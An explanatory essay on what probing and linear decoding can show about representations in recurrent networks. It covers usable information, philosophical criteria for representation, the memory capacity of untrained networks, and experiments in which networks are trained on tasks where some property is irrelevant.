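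If an unrestricted decoder can recognise a cat from the later stages of vision, one could also do so from the retina, or even from the pixels of a photograph. Yet no one thinks that the retina recognises cats. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, report that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", and point out that it applies to many artificial networks. If every input produces a distinct state at each layer, no information is lost, and a powerful enough decoder can extract the same information from any layer. Mutual information therefore can't be used to work out which layer does what.

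In a recurrent network, the state h(2) depends on the new input x(2) as well as on h(1), so the inequality does not limit how much information h(2) can carry about the new object. If the later pictures are unrelated to the first, the inequality still holds for the first object, and information about that object cannot increase once it is gone.

If "represents" means only "carries information about", the full-object claim is close to true by default. The pictures contain each object's location, category, identity and viewing angle, so the claim is false only if the network destroys some of that information. The low accuracy of linear decoders for irrelevant properties in single-feature networks doesn't prove that it did, because the information might have survived in a form that only a more complex decoder could read.

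### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a way out. They ask how much information an observer with limited abilities could extract. Let V be the family of decoders available to that observer, for example all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty is the loss of the best decoder in the family:

H_V(Y|h) = the smallest average of −log f[h](Y), over all f in V

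Usable information is the improvement over the best guess by the same family without seeing the state:

I_V(h→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|h)

If V contains every possible decoder, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with a fixed amount of noise, it is proportional to R², the share of variance a linear regression explains.

Processing can increase the amount of usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It contains all the information in the original, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader without the key gets almost nothing from it. Decryption makes the information usable. They describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) corrects this wording, explaining that the inequality still holds because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information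 easier to use.

A small recurrent example shows the same effect. Suppose unit a is +1 if the old object was on the left and −1 if it was on the right, and unit b encodes the new object's side in the same way. If all four combinations are equally frequent, a and b together provide 1 bit of information about whether the sides match. But no weighted sum of a and b separates the matches, (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), from the non-matches. The best linear decoder assigns a 50 per cent probability to a match in every case, so the linearly usable information is zero. If two further units compute tanh(a + b − 1) and tanh(−a − b − 1), their sum is about −0.23 for every match and −1.52 for every non-match, so a linear decoder can extract the full bit.

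Measuring information relative to a named family of decoders accounts for the retina, whose signals contain plenty of information about objects but very little that a linear decoder can use. The later stages of vision are useful because they reformat that information. Naming the family also makes explicit an assumption that researchers often leave unstated. *Conditional probing* (2021) includes the decoder family in its definition of a probing experiment and uses it to measure what a representation adds beyond a baseline.

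It is hard to say which family of decoders is the right one. Baker and colleagues note that a person's brain contains a decoder that gets from retinal signals to objects. That decoder can use the retina's format, much as someone with the key can use an encrypted file. We can rule out the retina as a representation of objects only if we limit the family to decoders that perform something like a single step of further processing.

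A recurrent network's update is non-linear, so a single linear step does not describe what the network does next. Ivanova and colleagues point out that most transformations between layers are non-linear, so a linear probe may misjudge what the next layer can extract. Lee and colleagues cite an example from Csordás and colleagues, who found that GRUs encode an item's position in a sequence in a concentric, onion-like code rather than along a straight direction.

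### What could be read and what is read

Even with the right family of decoders, usable information measures what the *best* decoder in that family could extract, and the network's own weights may not include that decoder or anything like it. The N-back readout, for example, has three outputs, so in a 256-unit network at least 253 independent directions do not affect the current answer, though they may affect later ones.

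Mallory's *Representation in LLMs* distinguishes the ways a medium can vary from the variations a system's operations are sensitive to. A medium can vary in more ways without the system's operations becoming sensitive to more of them. For example, a network that receives pictures has states that vary with location whether or not any of its operations respond to that variation.

Baker and colleagues point out that an engineer who wants to reuse a trained network for a new task only needs the right information to be there in a usable format. If a location decoder works on a network trained for a category task, that is good evidence that a new readout attached to the network could report locations, but much weaker evidence about how the network solves the category task.

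### What should count as a representation?

Baker and colleagues sort the existing views into three levels. At the first, any state that carries information about something represents it. At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, or in a format that the system could use, or both. At the third, the system must actually use it. They don't rank the levels, since each suits different research. Linearly decodable but irrelevant detail is a test case for the second level because it has a usable format but isn't useful, at least for the current task. They mention that researchers could decode objects' pose from the middle layers of a network trained only to categorise the objects. Whether pose counts as useful there depends on whether we consider only categorisation or the wider range of tasks for which pose might matter.

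The first level is the common usage in machine learning, where "representation" often just means the activity of some layer. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses related philosophical theories, on which representation consists in carrying information. It notes that probes are directly relevant to these theories, and that if such a theory is right, there is no special obstacle to a language model representing the world.

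These thinner accounts have two well-known problems. First, mutual information is symmetrical, so if the hidden state represents the chair's location merely by carrying information about it, the chair's location also represents the hidden state. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) avoids this by adding conditions about what the system does with the information. Second, these accounts have trouble with mistakes. Baker and colleagues imagine someone whose prism glasses flip the visual image, so that they reach left for an object on the right. Their visual system carries as much information as before, so an account based on information alone gives no grounds for saying that it misrepresents where the object is.

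Harding therefore proposes three criteria: the state must bear information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. A successful probe shows only that the first is met. The second requires an intervention that removes the information and worsens the system's output in the expected way. The third requires a possible case in which the rest of the system treats the input as having a property it lacks, so that correcting the state would improve the output. A decoder mislabeling a chair as "bottom left" does not establish such a case, because the error may lie entirely in the decoder.

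Harding's criteria are relative to a task, so in a network trained on several tasks, the same hidden state could represent location relative to the location task but not relative to the category task. If a category network does not use location, its hidden state fails the second criterion. It also fails the third, because an error about the chair's location could not make the network's answer wrong.

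Not everyone agrees that error needs a criterion of its own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as the marks of belief in a language model, and treats Harding's third criterion as redundant for identifying beliefs. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) regards the possibility of error as a test that any good theory should pass, not as part of what determines what a state represents. Harding, Chalmers and the 2024 paper all give use a role, as does Yetman, who illustrates it with a street map. The map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but people don't use that information when they navigate, so the map represents the streets and not the ink.

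Chalmers says that probing mainly tests for information, and that interventions can supply evidence about whether the system uses it. But he adds that a typical probe finds only a concept, such as *cat*, whereas understanding a system usually requires knowing which propositions it represents. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Likewise, decoding "chair" and "top left" doesn't show that the network represents the chair as having been at the top left. It also doesn't show whether the network is representing where a chair was or predicting where one will be.

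These accounts would give the same verdict on most of the five claims. Under all of them, decoding alone is enough to show that the location is decodable and, if the states come from after the chair has gone, that it is retained. Decoding alone does not show that training caused the location to be kept, and it shows that the location is bound to the chair only if the decoder recovers the pairing itself. The accounts differ on the claim that the network uses the location, and on what counts as a "representation".

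| View | Does decoding show that the network represents the location? | Does it show that the network uses it? |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying information is enough | yes | no, but use isn't required |
| Usable information is enough | yes, if the format suits the system; some versions also require relevance | no, but use isn't required |
| The decoder's dictum | very probably | probably, or at least that it could |
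| Ritchie and colleagues | no | no |
| Harding | no, only the first of three criteria is met | no |
| Yetman | no, it shows only that the state carries information | no |
| Chalmers | it is some evidence, stronger with interventions | no |

A defender of the full-object claim might still argue from retention to use. Baker and colleagues allow that a memory system can use information internally even if it never affects behaviour, as when someone remembers a detail that turns out not to matter. Perhaps a network that carries the chair's location forward uses it in this sense. But a network with random weights may carry it forward too, and if that counts as use, saying that a network uses a property adds nothing to saying that it retains it. The philosopher Nicholas Shea ties representation to internal processes that serve a task, and appeals to natural selection and learning to explain why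 such processes arise. On a view like this, the location's persistence would support the full-object claim much more strongly if learning had shaped the network to preserve it. That is plausible for a network trained on nine tasks, but much less so for one trained only on categories.

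## What untrained recurrent networks already carry

A recurrent network with random weights also carries information about past inputs, often in a form that a linear decoder can read. If a decoder can recover an object's location from a trained network, we need to know how well the same decoder does on an untrained copy before concluding that training led the network to store that location.

### Why random weights preserve past inputs

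The reason is easiest to see without the squashing function and the bias. If the state starts at zero, it is then a sum of all the inputs so far, each multiplied by W once for every step since it arrived:

h(t) = U x(t) + W U x(t−1) + W² U x(t−2) + …

A decoder can recover an old input if inputs of different ages leave different patterns in this sum. Suppose two units receive the same number at each step. The first keeps 90 per cent of its old value and the second keeps 50 per cent. After two steps,

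h₁ = x(2) + 0.9 x(1)
h₂ = x(2) + 0.5 x(1)

Neither unit alone is enough to recover x(1), but their difference is 0.4 x(1), so a linear decoder with weights 2.5 and −2.5 recovers it exactly. Another decoder, with weights −1.25 and 2.25, recovers x(2). Nobody chose 0.9 and 0.5 to store anything, and almost any other pair would work. Decoding would fail only if both units kept the same share, because they would then hold the same number. Random weights almost never produce equal shares, so a random linear network with N units can generally separate N inputs of different ages. Orhan and Pitkow (2019) demonstrated this with 100 units in *Improved Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks with Sequential Non-Normal Dynamics*, where a linear decoder perfectly reconstructed the first input from the noiseless state at step 100.

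The squashing function, the hyperbolic tangent, makes earlier inputs harder to decode. It gives different outputs for different inputs, so in principle it loses no information, but it compresses large values and mixes inputs of different ages in ways that a linear decoder can't undo. Orhan and Pitkow found that a non-linearity reduced decoding accuracy much as noise did. The loss was greater in a randomly connected network than in a chain, where each unit passes its value to the next and inputs of different ages interfere less.

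A random network is useful as a memory only if the effect of its starting state dies away. Researchers call this the echo state property. A linear network has it if the spectral radius of W, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. The same condition nearly always works for non-linear networks, although it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

### Reservoir computing

Reservoir computing, which dates from the early 2000s, uses this property of random networks. An engineer draws W and U at random, leaves them fixed, runs the inputs through the network and trains only the readout. This takes much less computation than training the whole network, and people have applied it to tasks such as speech recognition and time-series prediction. A researcher who fits a linear decoder to an untrained network follows the same procedure, but does so to learn what the state contains rather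 than to use the output.

*Streaming Recurrent Memory* (Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood, 2026) uses a related design for networks that learn from a continuous stream without keeping a record of it. In this setting, the network can't use an error at one step to correct how it stored an input many steps earlier. The recurrent unit therefore stores its inputs through fixed random weights, and training mainly adjusts how the unit reads them back. Making the storage weights trainable as well worsened recall.

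Whether a random state is useful depends on how it is read. In *The Reservoir Attention Network*, Leonhart (2026) attached a fixed random reservoir to GPT-2, an early language model, to carry a secret word from one run of the model to the next. When Leonhart added the reservoir's state to the model's internal activity, training left the model insensitive to it, and recall was at chance. When the model could look up the same state through its attention mechanism, recall was perfect, compared with 17 per cent when the reservoir was wiped.

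### Linear memory capacity

Jaeger proposed a measure of how much such a network holds in 2002. Feed the network a stream of independent random numbers, and for each delay k fit the linear decoder that best reconstructs the input from k steps back. Let r²(k) be the squared correlation between that input and its reconstruction, which is the share of the input's variance that the decoder recovers. The linear memory capacity is the sum over all delays:

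MC = r²(0) + r²(1) + r²(2) + …

Some researchers leave out k = 0, because the current input needs no memory.

For a single linear unit that keeps a fraction a of its value at each step, r²(k) = (1 − a²) a²ᵏ. With a = 0.9, the unit's state accounts for 19 per cent of the variance of the current input and 2.3 per cent of the variance of the input from ten steps back. With a = 0.5, it accounts for 75 per cent of the variance of the current input and less than a millionth of the variance of the input from ten steps back. In both cases r²(k) sums to exactly 1 over all delays, so the leak affects how the unit's capacity is spread over the delays but not the total.

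A network of N units has a capacity of at most N. We can rewrite the activity of the units as N uncorrelated signals. Because the inputs are also uncorrelated with one another, each signal's squared correlations with them add up to the share of its variance that they explain, which is at most 1. The total over all N signals is therefore at most N. This also holds for non-linear networks, as long as the inputs have stable statistics and the network has the echo state property.

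Independence matters because correlated inputs can make a network appear to remember. If every input were identical to the one before, a single unit could "reconstruct" the whole past from the present, and the sum would have no limit. *Memory and forecasting capacities of nonlinear recurrent networks* (2020) derives bounds for dependent inputs that also account for how strongly each input correlates with earlier ones. It also proves that a linear network's capacity for independent inputs equals the number of independent patterns among U, W U, W² U and so on.

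For random weights, that number is almost always N. Many published simulations gave lower values, and Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2023), in *Memory of recurrent networks*, traced the shortfall to numerical error. They conclude that much of the work on designing linear networks with more memory aimed to raise a capacity that was already at its maximum.

The memory capacity of non-linear networks can fall well short of N, and the reason may be unrelated to their design. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2025) proved in *Memory capacity of nonlinear recurrent networks* that changing only the size of the inputs can reduce the same random network's capacity from N to 1. Very small inputs stay in the nearly straight part of the squashing function, so the network behaves like a linear one. Very large inputs push every unit to its limit, so the state depends only on the current input. An untrained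 network is therefore a fair comparison only if its inputs have the same scale as the trained network's.

These results make it plausible that an untrained network could hold everything decoded in the N-back study. Specifying one of four locations takes three independent numbers, and specifying one of eight identities takes seven. The category follows from the identity. That makes ten numbers per picture and 60 for a trial of six pictures, while the GRUs had 256 units. Differences in viewing angle would use some of the remaining capacity, and having enough capacity doesn't guarantee that the network retains the right ten numbers for each picture.

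### What accuracy measures

A unit that keeps 90 per cent of its value at each step receives a single input of +1 or −1, then nothing for ten steps. The signal shrinks to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of its original size. A decoder that reads the unit's sign identifies the input correctly every time, and would still do so after 100 steps, when the signal is about 0.00003.

Now add random noise with standard deviation σ at each of the ten steps. Old noise leaks away just as the signal does, but new noise keeps arriving, and the accumulated variance is

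σ² (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … + 0.81⁹) ≈ 4.62 σ²

The standard deviation of the accumulated noise is therefore about 2.15σ. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the decoder's accuracy is the probability that the noise doesn't reverse the sign:

| Noise per step (σ) | Signal after ten steps | Accumulated noise | Decoder's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.21 | about 95% |
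| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.07 | about 63% |

The unit and its leak are the same in every row. Accuracy measures the signal relative to the noise. It does not show how strong the memory is or whether it has a purpose.

Other inputs can also act as noise. If the unit received a new +1 or −1 at each of the ten steps, with no other noise, the decoder's accuracy for the first input would fall to about 56 per cent. With more units, a decoder could subtract the later inputs, as in the two-unit example.

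Artificial networks usually run without noise once training is over, so a decoder can give a large weight to a trace that is too faint to have much effect on the network's own output. To find out how robust a trace is, a researcher can add a known amount of noise to the states before decoding. (Noise applied during training is a different matter, since it changes what the network learns.)

Noise also greatly reduces what some random networks can hold. Orhan and Pitkow summarise a 2008 result by Ganguli and colleagues, who measured how precisely a noisy linear network's state reflects each past input and added this up over all delays. For any network whose W is a pure rotation, the total is 1, regardless of the number of units. Only special arrangements, such as the chain, reach N. So random linear networks can reach their full theoretical capacity only without noise.

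### Experiments on untrained networks

Two studies from 2018 compared trained and untrained LSTMs on English sentences. The models are now mainly of historical interest, but the results still show how much random weights can contribute.

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, trained decoders to tell which of 1,000 words a sentence contained. Their untrained networks had random LSTM weights but received word vectors from an earlier, trained model. When the decoder was given each unit's largest value over the sentence, its accuracy was 88.8 per cent for the untrained network and 58.3 per cent after the network was trained to translate into French. For a network trained to reproduce its input sentence, accuracy was only 17.5 per cent. Reproducing a sentence clearly requires information about its words, and the researchers suggest that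 the network stores this information in a form their decoder can't easily read.

Training sometimes made decoding easier. When the decoder got only the final state, learning to translate raised its accuracy for words from 43.8 to 55.6 per cent. When the decoder again got the largest values, its accuracy at telling whether the object of a sentence was singular or plural rose with training from 81.9 to 89.1 per cent. Whether training adds or removes information thus depends on the property and on which part of the network's activity the decoder reads.

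Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, decoded the grammatical role of each word. For simple parts of speech, the best decoder scored 93.8 per cent on an untrained LSTM and 97.0 per cent on a trained one, although always choosing a word's most frequent tag already gave 89.9 per cent. They also tested a much finer set of over 1,300 tags and varied the amount of data for the decoder:

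| Share of the data the decoder learned from | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM | Word's most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.4% | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| 10% | 77.0% | 90.1% | 68.3% |
| 1% | 62.0% | 83.9% | 62.3% |

The untrained network appears to encode a good deal of grammar when the decoder has plenty of training data, but with 1 per cent of that data the decoder does no better than the most-frequent-tag baseline. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained states only preserve which words are nearby, and that a decoder with enough examples can memorise which tags go with which combinations of words. To test this, they trained decoders to name a neighbouring word from the hidden state, and the decoders did better on untrained LSTMs than on any trained one. This fits their explanation well, although their decoders were non-linear and had 1,000 hidden units, so they could memorise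 more than a linear decoder could.

The choice of decoder can also hide the effect of training. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, decoded speech sounds from three speech models, two of them built from GRUs. In one model, a linear decoder that read a single time step did only slightly better on the trained network than on the untrained one, while decoders that read the whole utterance showed a clear difference. Chrupała and colleagues argue that a good analysis method should clearly separate trained from untrained networks. That requirement is sensible for studying what training does but too strict for studying what a state contains, because both networks may really contain the information.

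These studies on language and speech provide little evidence about how long an untrained network's state retains information. Elsayed and colleagues tested this directly by giving untrained recurrent units sequences of five to eight symbols, followed by 0, 100, 200 or 500 waiting steps and then a question, such as whether a symbol had appeared or which symbol came after it. They fitted a new linear decoder to predict the answer from the state, and repeated this for ten tasks and ten random initialisations of each type of unit. Their own unit encoded and retained the information well in most tasks, and better overall than the others.

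Two features of the experiment favour long retention. The researchers initialised the units to forget slowly, so that most of the memory kept between 97 and 99.95 per cent of its value at each step. At the upper end, 78 per cent of the signal remains after 500 steps. The waiting symbol also never changed, so it interfered much less than a series of new objects would. The results show that an untrained state can last for hundreds of steps, but not that an ordinary GRU's state would last that long.

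Before training, all the units failed on two of the tasks, adding a sequence of digits modulo 3 and tracking an object under shuffled cups. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the information was absent at that stage. But their unit could identify the symbol at a given position, so it probably retained the digits and lacked their sum in a form that a linear decoder could read. After training, it did well on both tasks, so training may have added a computation rather than the memory itself.

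The closest match between trained and untrained networks comes from a non-recurrent network that builds molecules step by step, which A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) studied in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*. Linear decoders predicted a standard score of drug-likeness with an R² of 0.586 from the trained network and 0.581 from an untrained one. Across the eleven properties tested, the largest gain from training was 0.036. A linear decoder given only simple chemical descriptors, with no network, reached 0.61 for drug-likeness.

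Drug-likeness was this network's training reward, so the property was relevant to its task. After training, the network could generate high-scoring molecules, but the decoders were insensitive to that change in behaviour. A S and colleagues used only one random initialisation of the untrained network, which they acknowledge as a limitation, but a gap of 0.005 is hard to read as evidence of learning.

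### Running and reading the baseline

The baseline needs the same architecture, inputs and decoding procedure as the trained network, but with random weights. For the N-back networks, this means keeping the pretrained ResNet50 and resetting everything after it. The decoders should get the same number of examples and the same choice of settings. The researcher should also standardise the states first, because a decoder that penalises large weights does worse on states with small values. Several random initialisations are necessary because results vary between them. The memory capacity of the 12 random reservoirs Leonhart measured ranged from 17.4 to 20.7, excluding k = 0.

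The comparison should include steps after the object has gone, because an untrained N-back network would probably do well at the first step, where only the input layers matter. Another variant would keep the trained input layers and randomise only the recurrent weights. If the location could then no longer be decoded at later steps, that would mean the trained recurrent weights preserve it.

If decoding is much better in the trained network, training has made the property easier to decode, perhaps as a by-product. If it is much worse, training has removed the property or changed its format. Equal scores provide no evidence that training had an effect, but they don't rule one out. Both networks may score 100 per cent, and longer delays, added noise or fewer examples for the decoder might then separate them. Training may also have changed how the network uses the information, as with the molecules.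 Nor can the untrained baseline show how much of the accuracy comes from the decoder's own learning, which control tasks with arbitrary labels are designed to test.

A defender of the full-object claim can fairly reply that information in an untrained network is still stored, since reservoir computing relies on this. If a trained GRU carries the chair's location for three steps, it retains the location even if a random GRU can do the same. But if a random GRU can, we can no longer claim that training caused the network to keep the location. The finding would then be about recurrent networks in general, and we could not explain it by the demands of the N-back task.

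Lei and colleagues report no untrained baseline, and it is hard to predict how one would perform at later steps. They used Kaiming initialisation for the recurrent layers, which in its standard form gives a random W a spectral radius of about 1.4. This is above the level at which the effect of the starting state reliably fades, so an untrained vanilla network might scramble information about the earlier objects instead of preserving it.

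The baseline would also help explain why the single-feature and multi-feature networks differ. If untrained networks scored as high on irrelevant properties as the multi-feature networks, that would mean training on one property removes information about the others, while training on all three only preserves it. If untrained networks scored as low as the single-feature networks, that would mean training on all three makes the properties decodable.

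## Training experiments in which a property is irrelevant

Decoding from an untrained network shows which properties random weights preserve. To test whether a trained network carries a property because its task requires it, researchers can train the network on a version of the task in which the property is useless, then check whether a decoder can still recover it. If the decoder does as well as before, the task's requirements can't explain why the network carries the property.

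Two sets of experiments have trained recurrent networks on tasks that make a property irrelevant, and their results seem at first to conflict. Language networks kept grammatical properties that the researchers had made useless for the networks' task. Small networks with noisy units and a penalty on activity mostly lost a visual property that their task never required.

### Tense that never varies

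In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) used natural language inference, a task in which a network classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Several of their sentence encoders were bidirectional LSTMs (BiLSTMs), which process each sentence in both directions. The figures below are for the version that represents a sentence by its last hidden state.

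The researchers kept only pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help to tell the three answers apart. This left 69,652 of the 392,702 training pairs, so they trained a comparison network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They did the same with the number of the subject and of the object, keeping only singulars. They then froze the networks and trained decoders to recover the property from new sentences in which it varied. The verbs or nouns that carried the property in the decoder's test sentences did not appear in its training sentences, so the decoder could not succeed by memorising words.

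| Property | Pretrained word vectors, ordinary data | Pretrained word vectors, property held constant | Random word vectors, ordinary data | Random word vectors, property held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 80.43% | 78.44% | 63.88% | 62.88% |
| Number of the subject | 81.52% | 78.90% | 69.09% | 68.80% |
| Number of the object | 72.65% | 72.82% | 63.86% | 61.96% |

A decoder that always gave the same answer would score 50 per cent in every cell. Holding tense constant lowered the decoder's score by only two percentage points, and the other encoders gave similar results. The network trained only on the past tense was also slightly better at inference on past-tense sentences (63.9 per cent against 61.1), so the lack of variation did not impair its inference on them.

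The result shows that a decoder can recover a property from a network whose training task did not require encoding it. However, holding a property constant makes it irrelevant without training the network to discard it. If the training data contains no present-tense verbs, the difference between the tenses can't cause errors that training would correct. In the N-back category task, by contrast, location varies from object to object and could interfere with the answer. We also don't know whether ordinary inference data requires tense. If it doesn't, we would expect the two networks to score about the same.

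The researchers labelled tense automatically, with rules that agreed with the standard labels about 89 per cent of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the controlled data. Because their decoder was a small neural network with a hidden layer of 200 units, its success does not show that a linear decoder would have recovered the property.

### Information from the pretrained inputs

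The encoders started from GloVe vectors, which represent each word by 300 numbers learned in advance from large amounts of text. The right-hand half of the table gives the results when the word vectors started at random and were learned from the inference task. Accuracy for tense fell by about 16 points, whether or not tense varied in training. The decoder was 30 points above the baseline with pretrained vectors and only 14 points above it without them, so more than half of its margin over the baseline depended on information already in the pretrained vectors.

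The N-back networks also start from a pretrained stage, ResNet50, so the recurrent network doesn't need to learn to extract an irrelevant property, only to let it through.

Ravichander and colleagues also trained the encoders on all 392,702 ordinary pairs, and decoding accuracy was lower than after training on the smaller sample in all nine comparisons, which covered three kinds of BiLSTM and three properties. For the last-state BiLSTM with pretrained vectors, for example, accuracy for tense was 74.6 per cent, compared with 80.4 per cent for the smaller sample. The paper doesn't discuss this pattern, but it would make sense if training on the task gradually removed inherited information that the task used little. If so, how much irrelevant information a decoder finds depends partly on when training stops.

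With random word vectors, the decoders still scored 12 to 19 points above the baseline. The researchers report no results for an untrained encoder, so it is unclear whether training on the inference task produced this remaining information or whether random weights would have been enough to produce it.

### A letter inserted at random

To test a property that varies but is useless, Ravichander and colleagues made an artificial version of the task. The two "sentences" were strings of the letters a and b, up to 30 letters long, and the second followed from the first if both began with the same letter. The researchers then inserted a c, which had no bearing on the answer, into a randomly chosen half of the strings, at a random place after the first letter.

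A BiLSTM with 200 units got every answer right. A decoder detected from the network's last state whether the string contained a c, with an accuracy of 90.3 per cent against a baseline of 50.2. Since other letters usually followed the c, the network had to keep this information while processing later inputs. This is evidence that the network retained a property that was never relevant to its task, although the decoder was non-linear.

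A likely reason the irrelevant information remains is that removing it was not needed to reduce the training error. Once the network answers every question correctly and confidently, the error is close to zero and the weights hardly change, whatever else the state contains.

Across networks of 10 to 600 hidden units, accuracy on the task stayed about the same, but the smaller networks carried less information about the irrelevant property. Changing the size of the decoder had no such consistent effect. This suggests that a network keeps irrelevant information when it has spare capacity and gives priority to what the task needs when capacity is limited.

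They also tried to remove the c from the network's state. During training, they used a second classifier to detect the c from that state and adjusted the network's weights to make the classifier fail. It did fail, with an accuracy of between 39 and 49 per cent depending on the setting. But a new decoder, trained afterwards on the same kind of states, detected the c with an accuracy of at least 94 per cent in every setting, so the training had hidden the c from one particular classifier without removing it.

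### Noise and a penalty on activity

The networks in *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations* (Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues, 2025) had noisy units and a penalty on activity, two features that most artificial networks lack. The task came from an experiment with monkeys. A trial starts with half a second of fixation. One of two colours then appears for half a second, followed by a square or a diamond while the colour stays on. The shape has either thick or thin lines. The stimuli then disappear, and the network must report whether the combination of colour and shape earns a reward. The rule is an exclusive or (XOR). Each colour earns a reward with only one of the two shapes, so neither colour nor shape is informative alone.

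Line width never affects the reward, so it is always irrelevant. Colour is currently irrelevant only while it is on the screen alone, because the network needs it once the shape appears.

Each network had 50 units, whose activity followed

τ dx/dt = −x + W r + u + b + σ η

Here x is the vector of the units' internal activity, u is the input from the stimuli and η is random noise, which the noise level σ scales. The time constant τ is 50 milliseconds. A unit passes on a signal only if its internal activity is above zero. Its firing rate r equals x when x is positive and is zero otherwise. The decoders read r. Training minimised

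L = (error during the reward period) + (λ/2) × (‖r‖² added up over the whole trial)

The second term penalizes activity, to represent the energy that neurons use, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers trained ten networks for each of the 25 combinations of five noise levels (0.01 to 0.5) and five penalty strengths (0.0005 to 0.05).

Nearly all the combinations averaged above 95 per cent on the task, except where noise and penalty were both high. But linear decoders found very different things in the firing rates:

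| Noise | Penalty | Colour, before the shape appears | Width, while the shape is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | easy to decode | easy to decode |
| high | low | easy to decode | hard to decode |
| low | high | easy to decode | hard to decode |
| medium | medium | hard to decode | hard to decode |

Stroud and colleagues call the strategy in the top row maximal and the one in the bottom row minimal. Decoding never quite fell to chance, even in the minimal networks.

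Under every combination of settings, the early colour was at least as easy to decode as the width, although the researchers had expected that some networks might encode the width strongly and the early colour weakly. This makes sense because the network needs a route for colour to enter, so suppressing colour for only half a second requires a change in the network's dynamics, whereas shutting out the width takes only weaker input weights.

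In the networks with high noise and a low penalty, width became harder to decode as training went on, while colour and shape became easier. Noise alone can lower a decoder's score, but the noise level was the same throughout, so training must have weakened the width signal relative to the noise.

The researchers took the scores that define the strategies while the colour and the width were both still on the screen. The experiment therefore shows when training keeps a useless property from entering the firing rates, but it doesn't directly test whether a network forgets such a property after the stimulus disappears.

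### Why a small cost leaves so much behind

Stroud and colleagues also analysed a simpler linear model with one relevant stimulus and one that is always irrelevant. The best solution in this model does not respond to the irrelevant stimulus, since a response would add activity and could only interfere with the task. Yet the low-penalty networks retained information about the width. The researchers' explanation is that the loss is nearly flat around the best solution, so training may not reach it.

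A short calculation shows how flat it can be. Suppose both stimuli have two equally frequent values and vary independently. The relevant one shifts the firing rates by ±p/2 around their mean m, and the irrelevant one shifts them by ±q/2. The average of ‖r‖² is then

‖m‖² + ‖p‖²/4 + ‖q‖²/4

If the readout is insensitive to q, the irrelevant stimulus contributes only (λ/8)‖q‖² to the loss at each moment. Under plain gradient descent on the rates, q would shrink at a speed proportional to λ, so the same shrinkage would take a hundred times as long at the lowest penalty as at the highest. Stroud and colleagues used Adam, a training method that rescales its steps, so this exact ratio would not apply to their networks. In their networks with low noise and a low penalty, the decodability of both properties hardly changed during training.

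With enough noise, by contrast, training favours less overlap between the relevant and irrelevant responses. Suppose the relevant stimulus moves the state a distance of 1, and the irrelevant stimulus moves it a long way in a partly overlapping direction, with a cosine of 0.6 between the two. A linear readout can cancel the irrelevant movement by reading only at right angles to it, but then it picks up only 0.8 of the relevant signal. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, its accuracy is almost 100 per cent with or without the overlap. With noise of 0.5, the overlap lowers accuracy from about 84 to 79 per cent. The network can reduce the overlap by weakening the irrelevant response or by turning it to a right angle to the relevant one.

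The linear theory predicts that the strength of irrelevant coding depends mostly on the penalty, and that its overlap with relevant coding depends mostly on the noise. Simulations matched both predictions. The theory also predicts that moderate noise strengthens the response to the relevant stimulus, because a stronger signal is easier to distinguish from the noise, but that at high noise the penalty on the activity this requires becomes too large.

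Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, reached a compatible result for networks that filter a single input. Without noise, a huge range of weights produces exactly the same output, and training does not favor any one solution. With noise, it does. When the weights start small, those along the less noisy directions of the state space grow faster, and the network ends up using mainly these. If the noise is too strong and a penalty keeps the weights small, the best solution is to give no output at all, which is similar to how the networks of Stroud and colleagues failed when noise and penalty were both high. The model has no irrelevant input, so it bears on our question only indirectly. Noise reduces the number of equally good solutions, and so gives the network less freedom to carry useless information without making the solution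 worse.

### Colour below the threshold

The minimal networks still need the colour when the shape arrives, even though a decoder finds little colour information beforehand. Stroud and colleagues found out how this works by training networks with only two units, whose whole state can be plotted in two dimensions. In the networks with medium noise and penalty, both colours typically pushed the internal activity of both units below zero. The firing rates were then zero for either colour, so they contained no colour information to decode and incurred no penalty. But the internal activity still differed between the colours.

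Suppose a unit's internal activity, x, is −1 for one colour and −2 for the other. Its firing rate, r, is zero in both cases. If the shape then adds 2.5, x rises to 1.5 or 0.5, both above the threshold, so r now differs between the colours. A decoder that reads x could separate the colours from the start, while one that reads r could do so only once the shape has appeared.

The effect was less complete in the 50-unit networks. As noise or penalty increased, a larger share of the colour inputs became negative, and networks with more negative inputs had weaker early colour decoding (r = −0.9). A version with a smooth squashing function gave similar results.

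This kind of storage depends on continuing input. Units affect one another only through their firing rates, so when all the rates are zero, the term W r in the equation vanishes and the network can't refresh its own state. If the colour disappeared, its trace would decay with a time constant of 50 milliseconds, and less than a ten-thousandth of it would remain after half a second. The trace lasts in this task because the colour stays on the screen. The fully silent state therefore explains how a property can be absent from the firing rates while it is still in the input, but it would not work as a memory across a long delay.

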